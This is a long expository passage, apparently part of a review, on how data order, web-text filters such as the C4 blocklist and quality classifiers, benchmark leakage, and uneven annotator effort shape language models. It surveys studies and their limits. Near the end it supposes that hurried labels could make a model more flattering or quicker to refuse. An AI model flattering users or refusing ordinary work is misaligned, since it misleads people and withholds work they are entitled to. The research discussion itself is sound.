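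*Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) avoids that problem. The experiment inserted a phase of abstract, non-linguistic data at one of five points in the pretraining of a 135-million-parameter model. The phase had its own optimizer, and the language schedule paused while it ran. After fine-tuning on question answering, the models that had seen the abstract data before any ordinary text gained the most, so the last data do not always have the largest effect. All these experiments measured gains in loss or test scores, which provide little evidence about whether late placement changes a model's opinions or manners.

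### Orders that nobody designed

Developers who put data last on purpose can test the result, but other orders come from how files are stored or when work gets finished. If a corpus is stored by source or crawl date, a program that reads the files in sequence and shuffles only the few thousand documents it holds in memory will mix neighbouring documents but keep the overall order. Deadlines can also affect the order. If a team finishes cleaning a collection of court judgments after pretraining has started, the judgments can only go into the rest of that stage or into a later one. They then influence the model more if the learning rate is still high and less if it is close to zero, though the team intended neither effect.

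The size of such effects is unknown, because researchers have mostly tested orders they designed themselves. One of those tests shows that an order chosen for one purpose can introduce a second order as well. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) trained Pythia models on 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text from many sources, and changed only the order of the passages. One order was random, and the others sorted the passages by how common their words were, by the age at which people usually learn those words, or by how varied their verbs were.

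Sorting by word frequency also rearranged the sources. Computer code and programming questions came early, medical abstracts near the middle, and general web pages late. Averaged over five model sizes, models trained in this order scored about 14 points lower than models trained in random order on a grammar test involving phrases such as "at most". Models trained on text sorted by verb variety scored about 9 points higher than those trained in random order on a test of questions such as "What did she buy?" Elgaar and Amiri can't say how much of either difference comes from the property they sorted by and how much from the accidental order of sources.

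The differences were mostly in a few skills, and they shrank as the models grew. The advantage on questions was largest in models with 14 to 70 million parameters and absent at 410 million. Random order also made training less stable, mainly in the smallest models. At a billion parameters, where the budget covered only two of the four orders, the differences were again small. This is good evidence against assuming that order effects in tiny models also occur in large ones.

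With little data, order can matter more. In *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data*, Schoenegger, Thoma and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 100 million parameters on a collection of 10 million words. They sorted the documents by an estimate of how much each one influenced predictions of the others. Some of these orders beat random order by more than 10 percentage points with one type of model and more than 4 with another. But neither ascending nor descending order was reliably better than the other, so even people who design an order may be unable to predict its effect.

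LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, makes a much stronger claim: that the order of examples is an information channel separate from their content. The mathematics behind it is standard. Let g_A and g_B be the gradients of two batches, and let H_A and H_B describe the curvature of their losses, meaning how fast each gradient changes as the parameters move. For small steps, the difference between training on A then B and training on B then A is roughly

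η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B)

If a running average moves a fraction s of the way toward each number it reads, reading a then b gives an estimate that differs by s²(b − a) from reading b then a, so the estimate ends up nearer to whichever number came last. In a neural network, changing the order of examples can shift the weights in any direction. These differences mostly cancel when the program reshuffles the data on every pass, but they can add up when it repeats one fixed order.

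LeDoux trained a small network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973. The training set held 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible pairs. The network got 0.30% of new sums right after 5,000 passes when the pairs were reshuffled on every pass, but it reached 99.5% in fewer than 700 passes with either of two fixed orders. One of the fixed orders was a random shuffle that LeDoux reused on every pass, so an accidental order can help a great deal if it repeats. Sorting the pairs by their answers stopped the network from learning at all.

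This result doesn't transfer easily to language models. Developers usually make about one pass over web text, so no order repeats hundreds of times. In a smaller version of the task, where the training set held 26.5% of all pairs, fixed orders sped up learning by only about 20%, and LeDoux ran that comparison with a single random seed. LeDoux also reports that about 85% of the gradient accumulated over each pass depended on order. This was true even of the reshuffled run, which learned almost nothing, so the figure doesn't measure how much order contributed to learning. LeDoux infers that accidental order has shaped every model trained on shuffled data. Some effect is likely, but experiments on adding numbers can't show how large it is in a language model.

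### What shuffling removes

Developers normally shuffle training data. Thorough shuffling breaks any link between a document's position and its source, date or subject, but a document's weight still depends on where it lands. The dips that Bergsma and colleagues measured appeared in shuffled data. This hardly matters for a category with a million documents, because shuffling spreads them evenly through the run. But a subject with only three documents may by chance have all three near the start, where the model retains them poorly.

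The kinds of text a model can use also change during a shuffled run. In *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) examined 18 runs of Pythia models and close variants. They estimated how far each example's update moved the model towards its final parameters. By this measure, literary text was relatively more helpful early in training, and text about science and computing was relatively more helpful later. Like some attribution methods, the measure follows the training path, but it tracks distance between parameters rather than changes in behaviour. It therefore doesn't show that moving literature to the start would produce a better model, or even a different one.

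Some of these runs changed only the data order and others only the starting parameters, with three runs of each kind at 160 million parameters. Changing the starting parameters left the pattern almost the same, while changing the order produced somewhat more variation. The broad shift from literature to science appeared in both cases. With so few runs of one small model, this is weak evidence that order matters more than the starting parameters, but it suggests that part of the variation between runs comes from the particular random shuffle of the data.

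Shuffling also changes the order only within a training stage, so even well-shuffled preference data all comes after pretraining. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) tested whether a model retains information about the order of its training stages. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with an invented one, so that the model could not rely on facts it had already learned. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, on one group after another, with five passes over each.

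They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally while it processes a text, to distinguish people in the first group from people in the last. It was right more than 90% of the time about people left out of its training. When the researchers mixed all six groups from the start, probes did no better than guessing. Next, they took the model that had learned the groups in sequence and trained it for 30 more passes on all six mixed together. The probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, still above the 50% expected from guessing, so the mixed training had weakened the trace of the earlier order without erasing it.

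The trace seems to reflect mainly how recently the model saw the material. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained on an earlier group again at the end, that group moved to the most recent position. But training on a group for 15 passes instead of five also moved it in the "recent" direction, so extra repetition can look like recency.

A model that encodes when it learned something doesn't necessarily favor what it learned later. A model fine-tuned to report which of two training stages an unfamiliar name came from was right about 80% of the time, so it can use the information. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim that models do so in ordinary use, and their largest model had 8 billion parameters. A more direct test would teach a model one answer in an early stage and a conflicting answer in a later one, then check which it gives. The researchers leave such conflicts to future work.

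## Filters that decide what is left out

A document that a filter removes has an effective weight of zero, no matter how many copies the web contains or where they would have come in the training order. Losing one document rarely matters, because others usually contain similar material. But a filter applies the same test to every document, so if text in a certain dialect or on a certain subject tends to fail, the documents that could have made up for the loss tend to fail too. Redundancy therefore protects much less against filtering than against random deletion.

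### From a cheap test to a weight of zero

Nobody can read billions of web pages, so filters test for features that a program can measure with little compute and that usually accompany the kind of text developers want. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, applied five common filters to the same random sample of Common Crawl and measured how much text each one kept.

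| Filter | What the program checks | What the check stands for | Tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | A classifier's score for how likely the page is to be English | Text that an English-language model can use | 28.2% |
| Repetition | The share of lines, paragraphs and word sequences that repeat within the page | Informative content | 45.3% |
| Stop words | At least two uses of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" or "with" | Ordinary English prose | 50.4% |
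| RefinedWeb | All of the above and several similar rules | Clean English prose | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | The RefinedWeb rules, then deduplication and a quality classifier | Text that makes models better | 2.1% |

Each filter measures a document and discards it if the result falls on the wrong side of a threshold. A song with a long refrain can fail the repetition test for the same reason as a spam page, and a table of melting points can fail the stop-word test because it contains no sentences.

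A page has to pass every filter in a full pipeline. If the first three filters rejected text independently, only about 6% of the tokens would pass all three. RefinedWeb keeps 13% even with its extra rules, so the filters must often reject the same pages. One reason is that pages in other languages rarely contain English stop words, so they tend to fail both the language filter and the stop-word filter.

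### A word list made for a search box

A blocklist is an even simpler filter, which discards any page that contains a forbidden word. The best-documented case is C4, the early web corpus whose punctuation rule also removed headings. To remove offensive language, its developers used a list that Shutterstock, a stock image company, had compiled to filter search suggestions and recommendations. According to the notes to Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, the company used the question "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" That question is sensible for a search box, where users can still type a word that was wrongly blocked from the suggestions, but in C4 a wrongly blocked word removed whole pages.

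Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version built without the blocklist. C4's developers meant the list to remove offensive language, but it also removed a disproportionate share of long pages. It cut about 8% of the pages but 21% of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the pages that stayed. A longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. If one word in 10,000 is on the list and these words are scattered at random, a 400-word page passes 96% of the time and a 5,000-word page 61% of the time.

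Much of the removed text was not about sex. Dodge and colleagues used a program to sort 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 of the groups, containing 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with science, medicine and health, or with law and politics.

They also used a program trained on tweets to label each page with the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned English. Labels learned from tweets may be unreliable for web pages, however. The blocklist accounts for only part of the shortage of these dialects in C4. African American English made up 0.07% of the pages in the finished corpus and, judging from the removal rates, only about 0.11% before the blocklist was applied. Most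 of the shortage must therefore have come from the web itself, from C4's other filters or from mislabelling.

Mentions of sexual orientation were more strongly associated with removal than mentions of race or ethnicity. Dodge and colleagues read a sample of 50 removed pages and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were not offensive or sexual. By that count, most of these pages were offensive or sexual, but the blocklist also removed discussions of same-sex marriage. They recommended against using blocklists on web text, partly because hateful writing often contains no forbidden word. They expected models trained on C4 to handle text by and about minorities poorly, but did not test this by training models with and without the blocklist.

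### Which people the filters flag

A more recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested the same Shutterstock word list alongside a list of slurs and two classifiers that detect toxic or abusive language. It used English sentences from a 2024 Common Crawl snapshot that mentioned people's gender or region of origin. The Shutterstock list flagged 76.8% of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender (non-transgender) people, along with 61.4% of sentences mentioning women and 47.3% of those mentioning men. The slur list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones (3.5% against 5.7%), and the two classifiers treated the groups almost alike.

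Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages from the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, not from all web text. The Shutterstock list could therefore flag sentences about both groups at the same rate and still produce the audit's percentages. If it flagged five in every thousand web sentences about each group, and the other filters flagged a further 1.5 per thousand about transgender people and 5.3 per thousand about cisgender people, the list would account for 77% of the flagged sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people. The audit does show that flagged sentences about transgender people usually contain a word from the list. It doesn't show how much more often, if at all, the list removes sentences about transgender people than those about cisgender people across the web as a whole.

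Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided which they would remove. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. For example, one of the toxicity classifiers flagged a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, but a student wanted to keep it because people with warts might need the information. The students would also have removed some text that all four filters passed, including an advertisement for sexual webcam shows.

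Stranisci and colleagues deliberately over-represented sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, which are probably the harder cases, so the 88.5% is not an estimate for flagged text in general. The two students gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but they would have agreed on about 72% by chance because both wanted to keep most of them. Their agreement beyond chance was only moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 1 is perfect). They also judged single sentences, whereas C4's rule removes whole pages. Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so their audit can't show whether the filtering changes how a model behaves.

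### Quality as resemblance to a reference set

A blocklist specifies what to remove. A quality classifier starts from a reference set, a collection of documents that somebody considers good, and keeps the web pages that score as most similar. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, describe the usual procedure. A program converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content. A simple classifier then learns to distinguish documents in the reference set from an equal number of ordinary web pages. It gives every page on offer a score between 0 and 1, and the curators keep a chosen fraction from the top. For a perfect classifier, the score of a page x is

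s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is how common such a page is in the reference set and p_web(x) is how common it is on the web.

The score depends only on the ratio between a kind of page's share of the reference set and its share of the web, so a page can score highly without being typical of the reference set. If one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web, it scores 0.67. If another kind makes up 0.1% of the reference set and 0.01% of the web, it scores 0.91, although it is 20 times rarer in the reference set.

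Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on the selected pages. One of their reference sets was OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers written by a language model. As they filtered more strictly, the models got better at a test of school science questions. But the models trained on the most strictly filtered pages were worse at predicting OpenOrca's text than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The filter seems to help mainly by removing bad pages. Curators who choose a reference set so that the training data will resemble it may not get that resemblance, even if benchmark scores improve.

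The choice of reference set also affects whose writing passes the filter. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, from its published description. Their reference set was Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users recommended. They ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools or from richer, more educated or more urban areas.

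Each of these effects was small. The average score rose by one percentage point for every 14 points of extra urban population, for every 17 points of extra college graduates, or for each doubling of home values. A school in a county that is 70 points more urban than another school's, with 34 points more graduates nearby and homes worth four times as much, has an expected score about nine points higher. Together, all the social factors in the analysis explained 14% of the variation between schools.

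Subject and form affected the scores more. Among opinion pieces, doubling the length raised the score by nine points, as much as the gap between those two schools. Pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. The filter gave similar scores to reliable and unreliable news outlets, and it rated Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays below fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues describe the filter's preference for text from richer, urban and educated areas as an unintended consequence of trying to exclude text unlike Wikipedia and mainstream news. They did not measure how much this preference changed GPT-3.

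### Short texts and leaked test questions

The copy of GPT-3's filter favoured long articles, but a classifier that Nait Saada and colleagues trained with OpenOrca as its reference set favoured short ones. Texts in OpenOrca are shorter than ordinary web pages, so the classifier could use length to distinguish the two. Restricting the lengths of the reference texts did not remove this preference. It disappeared only when the team also matched the lengths of the ordinary web pages used for comparison. The preference did not appear when the reference set was KnowledgePile. A developer who switches reference sets to improve test scores could therefore unintentionally change how many long documents a model is trained on.

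Filters can also raise the share of test questions in the training data. Benchmark questions often leak onto the web, sometimes with their answers. For *GAPERON*, a report on a family of French and English models, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) hid 35 questions from three benchmarks, with their answers, among 99,965 web pages. They then ranked the whole collection with four quality classifiers. The top 5% according to the classifier used for DCLM-Baseline included every hidden question from two of the benchmarks, MMLU (a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). If curators kept only that 5%, those questions would make up 20 times as large a share of the training data as before.

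The classifier probably ranks benchmark questions highly because its reference set combines synthetic instructions and answers with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A short question followed by a direct answer resembles those examples, and a typical benchmark item has that form. Godey and colleagues trained their own classifier on ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it did not rank the benchmark questions much higher.

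They also searched the training data of two generations of OLMo, the Allen Institute's model family. The exact wording of 24% of MMLU questions appeared in the data for OLMo 2, which used the DCLM classifier, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. Some of the matches are false, since a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" can appear in unrelated text. The two datasets also differ in more than their filters.

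The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched MMLU questions than on the rest. But one of Godey and colleagues' own models had the same gap, and an older model from Meta had a gap of 3.9 points. The matched questions may therefore be easier, or may have leaked into many datasets. If a filter does let in test questions, developers could easily mistake the higher scores for a sign of better data, because they often choose filters by the benchmark scores of small trial models.

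### Training without a filter

These problems would matter less if developers could stop filtering, and Mohri and colleagues found that they might be able to with enough compute. They made five filtered versions of a pool of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, using the filters in the table above. They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on each version and on the unfiltered pool, often making many passes over the same text. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually predicted new text better after training on the unfiltered pool than on any filtered version. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool showed no sign of overtaking the versions made with the first four filters.

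The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, arguably too few for a fair comparison. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested that filter with 100 million tokens, and the unfiltered pool still gave better results once the models were large enough and had trained long enough.

When the team deliberately added web pages with their words in random order, small models got worse. But a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the scrambled pages than without them, except in the most extreme mixture, which contained eight times as much scrambled text as real text. A scrambled page about France still has "France" near "Paris", so a large enough model can learn something from it. Mohri and colleagues suggest that large models have enough capacity to process bad text separately from good text, whereas in small models the two interfere.

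The compute needed for unfiltered text to overtake the RefinedWeb version grows quickly with the size of the pool. For a model with a billion parameters, this took about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, but about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion. For the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that the crossover would come at about 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ they cite for the largest training runs. With four passes over the full pool, that much compute would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters. Two ways of fitting the trend gave similar answers, but both extrapolate to a pool 24,000 times the size of the largest one tested.

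Current filters are therefore still useful, at least for prediction, and Mohri and colleagues expect them to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck. Fang and colleagues found that repeated passes over strictly filtered data can beat one pass over a larger collection. Their finding is compatible with this because it comes from smaller compute budgets. But the best filter depends on the size of the model and the length of training, so a filter that performs best in small trial runs may discard text that a much larger model could have used.

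The experiment measured loss and some simple benchmarks, and did not test what the models value. The loss was averaged over educational web pages, synthetic texts, and C4, which had already been through the blocklist. A low loss on C4 is therefore weak evidence of how well a model handles the dialects that C4 mostly lacks. It also does not measure which opinions or manners a model picks up from unfiltered text, which contains real abuse as well as the harmless pages that filters remove by mistake.

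Mohri and colleagues argue that little of the unfiltered web is actively harmful, because most poor text is irrelevant rather than wrong. For exam questions about world religions, they found an average of 5.9 documents supporting the correct answer and almost none contradicting it. Many moral and political questions have no agreed answer, however, so what a model learns may depend on the balance between opposing documents. In an appendix, the paper uses a simple theory in which a model's answer is a weighted vote among similar training documents. Suppose 60% of the relevant documents take one side, and a filter keeps half of those but only a quarter of the others. With equal weights, the first side's share of the vote becomes

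(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 75%

A filter can have this effect without detecting opinions if people on one side tend to write longer pages or use more of the words on a blocklist. These studies did not test whether real filters shift a trained model's opinions this way. Testing that would require scoring the rejected documents as well as the kept ones.

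## Uneven annotation effort

Much post-training data comes from people whom developers pay to write examples, label them or choose between answers. The effort behind each label can vary in three ways. People may contribute different numbers of labels, and a person's share of the labels determines how much their judgment weighs in training. The number of people who judge an item can also differ, which affects how reliable its label is. Finally, some judgments may get less time and attention than others, and lapses of attention cause errors that may lean in one direction.

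### A few people supply most of the labels

A reward model usually gives each answer a score r and assumes that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds one equally weighted term to the loss, so a rater who supplies 5,000 of 100,000 comparisons supplies 5% of the terms, and one who supplies 50 supplies 0.05%. Anything peculiar to the first rater's judgment therefore counts a hundred times as much as anything peculiar to the second's.

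In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic researchers asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. When the researchers reviewed the workers to decide whom to keep, about 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. That figure dates from the review, so the share in the finished dataset may differ.

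The K_eff formula for the number of distinct meanings in a dataset also applies to the people who label it. If 20 people supply 80% of the labels, the effective number of raters is at most 31, however many others share the remaining 20%. Bai and colleagues largely let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, hoping to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd. They picked workers for the quality of their writing, on the theory that good writers would also be good judges. They therefore planned for the workers' writing to influence the data, but mostly didn't plan how the workers' particular ideas of helpfulness would. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers', they matched only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

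Newer figures are scarce. *Hotter and Colder* (2025) describes a set of Icelandic blog comments that 170 people labelled for sentiment, emotion and bias. They gave a mean of 113.7 labels each but a median of only 27.5, so the less active half supplied at most 12% of the total. Participation also fell for later tasks, so the order of the tasks partly determined how many labels each received.

Concentration matters only if the most active contributors judge differently from everyone else. They may judge better because they have had more practice, or worse because they hurry. Neither project trained models with and without data from its most active contributors, so the size of the effect is unknown.

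### How many people judge each item

Suppose each rater independently picks the better answer 70% of the time. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. But a budget of 15,000 judgments covers either 15,000 comparisons judged once or 3,000 judged five times. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) notes that large projects typically collect only one judgment per comparison.

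Even when several people judge a comparison, standard training gives a 3–2 vote the same effect as a 5–0 vote, as Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. Their method first estimates how reliable each rater is. It estimates the right answers from the votes, checks how often each rater matches them, gives more weight to the raters who match more often, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. It then weights each comparison by how strongly the reliable raters agree. If all five raters are equally reliable, a 3–2 vote gets a weight of 0.51 and a 5–0 vote gets 0.88.

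Huang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, a public dataset in which 227 people judged 10,461 comparisons, with four judgments for each. On a set of difficult requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model beat an older GPT-4 model 43.7% of the time after standard training and 46.6% with the new method. This is some of the most direct evidence that the reliability of labels affects a finished model, although a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's win rate on the same test fell from 78.2% to 77.1% with the new method.

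The weights themselves may not explain the gain. When the team kept the agreement weights but dropped the reliability estimates, the Llama model won only 42.5%, slightly less than with standard training. The estimates also changed which comparisons the model trained on. With them, 29% of comparisons counted as ties, against 12% under simple voting, and the program discards ties before training. The method is therefore partly a filter on contested items, and it can remove disagreement that comes from raters' different values as well as from carelessness.

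Kaufmann and colleagues got a clearer benefit from using rater agreement in the same dataset. They trained reward models to score two answers further apart when the four raters agreed more. This raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 points and matched the standard method's score with about 30% fewer comparisons. They did not train a language model with these rewards.

### Time and attention

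The time a rater takes might also indicate how strong a preference is, since people tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better. Kaufmann and colleagues tested this by ranking comparisons from fastest to slowest, separately for each rater because some people are quicker than others. In simulated data with a built-in link between speed and preference, the method needed only 61% to 83% of the data to match standard training. Response time did not help in MultiPref, possibly because raters also had to explain their choices, so the recorded times cover much more than the decision.

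Speed was also a poor guide to carelessness in a study of sentiment labels. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (May 2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, in a training round and seven batches. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what random labelling would produce. The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds per label to under 9, but the largest speed-up came early, while agreement was still high.

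Runs of identical labels averaged 1.4 to 1.5 labels in the training round and 1.7 to 1.9 by the last two batches, although the increase was steady for only two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues consider this consistent with labelling without paying much attention, but the evidence is weak. About 15% of the tweets in the finished dataset are positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, and labels in those proportions would form runs averaging about 1.6 labels in random order. A late batch with few positive tweets would produce longer runs even if the students were paying full attention.

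The best predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The long gaps were mostly in the later batches, which ran into the end of the semester, so the effects of delay, tiredness and deadlines are hard to separate. The labelling software hid the students' answers from one another, but students working at the same time could still have talked.

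A larger experiment shows how saving effort can push errors in one direction. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check ten figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and planted errors in some. A random half of the participants had to type in the right number whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but it also rejected fewer correct ones. Its accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and the difference disappeared in a fuller statistical analysis. The extra typing had shifted errors towards accepting the suggestions, which the accuracy figures alone don't show.

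Motivation did not seem to be the main problem, since offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Participants with a favourable view of AI missed more errors. Participants caught 82% of mistyped numbers but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules, which suggests that some errors came from the difficulty of the task and that no amount of attention would prevent them.

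### Which errors average out

Suppose careful raters would prefer answer A with probability p₀, but a share q of the judgments are random clicks. The recorded preference is then

p = (1 − q)p₀ + q/2

If p₀ is 80% and a fifth of the clicks are random, raters choose A 74% of the time. The reward model still scores A higher, but the gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. Collecting more labels from the same raters would not restore the gap. If raters tire more on some subjects than others, the model will learn weaker preferences on those subjects.

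Some reward models allow for uneven effort by multiplying the reward gap r_A − r_B by a number β for each rater. β is close to zero for someone who clicks at random. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, many such models assume that a rater's expertise is the same in every context. They therefore cannot represent someone who is careful in the morning and exhausted by evening. A low β also cannot represent fatigue that makes a rater favour a particular kind of answer, because it only moves the predicted probabilities towards 50–50.

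Inconsistent ratings may be biased in one direction. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Raters who often gave very different scores to similar prompts also gave scores about 13 points lower overall. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Inattention probably doesn't fully explain the inconsistency, because it persisted among raters who had passed attention checks. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may be an artifact of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would improve a reward model.

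Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a specific kind of lean. They suggest that raters under prolonged strain, for example from reading distressing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. This is a hypothesis, and they present no data that confirm it. Their mathematics shows why such a bias would matter if it exists. If a share f of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of preferring the comforting answer by δ, then

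recorded preference = p₀ + fδ

With f at 20% and δ at 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels would average out independent errors with no common direction, but the split would settle at 53% to 47%. This shift adds about 0.12 to the gap between the two scores, and further training can amplify it. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

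The shift remains even if the raters never influence one another. Shared conditions also reduce the number of independent opinions. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters (1,000/(1 + 199 × 0.1)).

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose looking for the bias in finished models with an audit of 200 prompts, divided equally among trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Auditors would collect at least five answers to each prompt and measure, among other things, how soon an answer validates the user's feelings and how much validation comes before any advice. Extra validation only on the distressing subjects would fit the hypothesis, whereas equal warmth on all subjects would suggest general training for friendliness. Even a clear match would not identify the cause,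 since a company may deliberately make its model comforting. Identifying the cause would require records of what individual raters had seen, or an experiment that compared raters under neutral and stressful conditions.

### Working conditions and raters who use AI

Most public evidence of strain comes from people who moderate content or label it for safety, and much less is known about those who compare answers. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, reports on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 66% spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks. Only 30% were paid for such time. Of those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks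 they weren't adequately trained for. The survey relied on workers' own reports and did not check their labels, but under the conditions it describes, workers may lose money if they take the time to be careful.

Annotators can save time by letting an AI do the rating. Fortune's *A.I.’s exploitation of human workers could come back to bite it* (2023) reported that many labellers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform were already doing so. In September 2026, 404 Media's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* reported the same practice among people who train OpenAI's models. Cox (2026) based the report on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. Several people had been fired for using AI. Some of the projects involve more than 10,000 contractors. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, telltale punctuation and very fast work, but they may not use AI-detection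 software, which one document calls unreliable. The report doesn't establish how many AI-made labels escape notice or reach training.

If many raters consult the same model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, which an average cannot remove. They will also agree with one another, so a method that judges reliability by agreement may give them extra weight. (Models can also pass on traits through the text they write, which is a separate problem.)

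A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. Picking the worst answer distorts the data twice as much as choosing at random. If careful raters prefer A 80% of the time, the recorded preference falls to 78.5% when 5% of judgments are random and to 77% when those judgments are reversed. The contractor doubted that this made much difference among hundreds of raters, which is probably right for one person acting alone, unless that person is among the few who supply most of the labels.

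### Linking effort to a model's behaviour

Little direct evidence connects the effort put into an example with the behaviour of a finished model. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they inferred reliability from patterns of agreement and did not observe or control how hard annotators worked. Most of the other studies examine only the labels or the reward model.

A better experiment would randomly assign raters to judge the same set of answer pairs either while rested and with ample time, or late in a long shift under a tight time limit. Researchers would train several models on each set of labels, using the same recipe and the same number of judgments per pair. As a control, they would train a third group of models on the careful labels, with enough of them flipped at random to match the rate of disagreement in the hurried labels. If the hurried and randomly flipped labels produced similar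 models, the harm would come from noise alone. If the models trained on hurried labels were, for example, more flattering or quicker to refuse, the errors would be systematic, and collecting more hurried labels would not correct them.

Concentration would be easier to test, because MultiPref records who made each judgment. Researchers could draw training sets of equal size from it, some dominated by a few raters and others spread evenly across raters, using the same comparisons as far as the overlap between raters allowed. They would have to repeat this with several groups of dominant raters, since any one group might be unusually good or bad.

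## Annotators' habits in the labels

Even careful, well-rested annotators can leave patterns in the data, because anyone who writes or judges thousands of examples develops habits. An *annotator artifact* is a regularity in labels that comes from how annotators work rather than from the task. A model may learn this regularity instead of the task. Collecting more labels doesn't average it out, because the error is systematic.

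### Labels that half the question gives away

The classic case comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. To build SNLI, a dataset published in 2015, researchers showed crowdworkers photo captions and asked them to write three new sentences for each. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction). The new sentence alone shouldn't reveal its label, because a sentence like "There are animals outdoors" follows from some captions and contradicts others.

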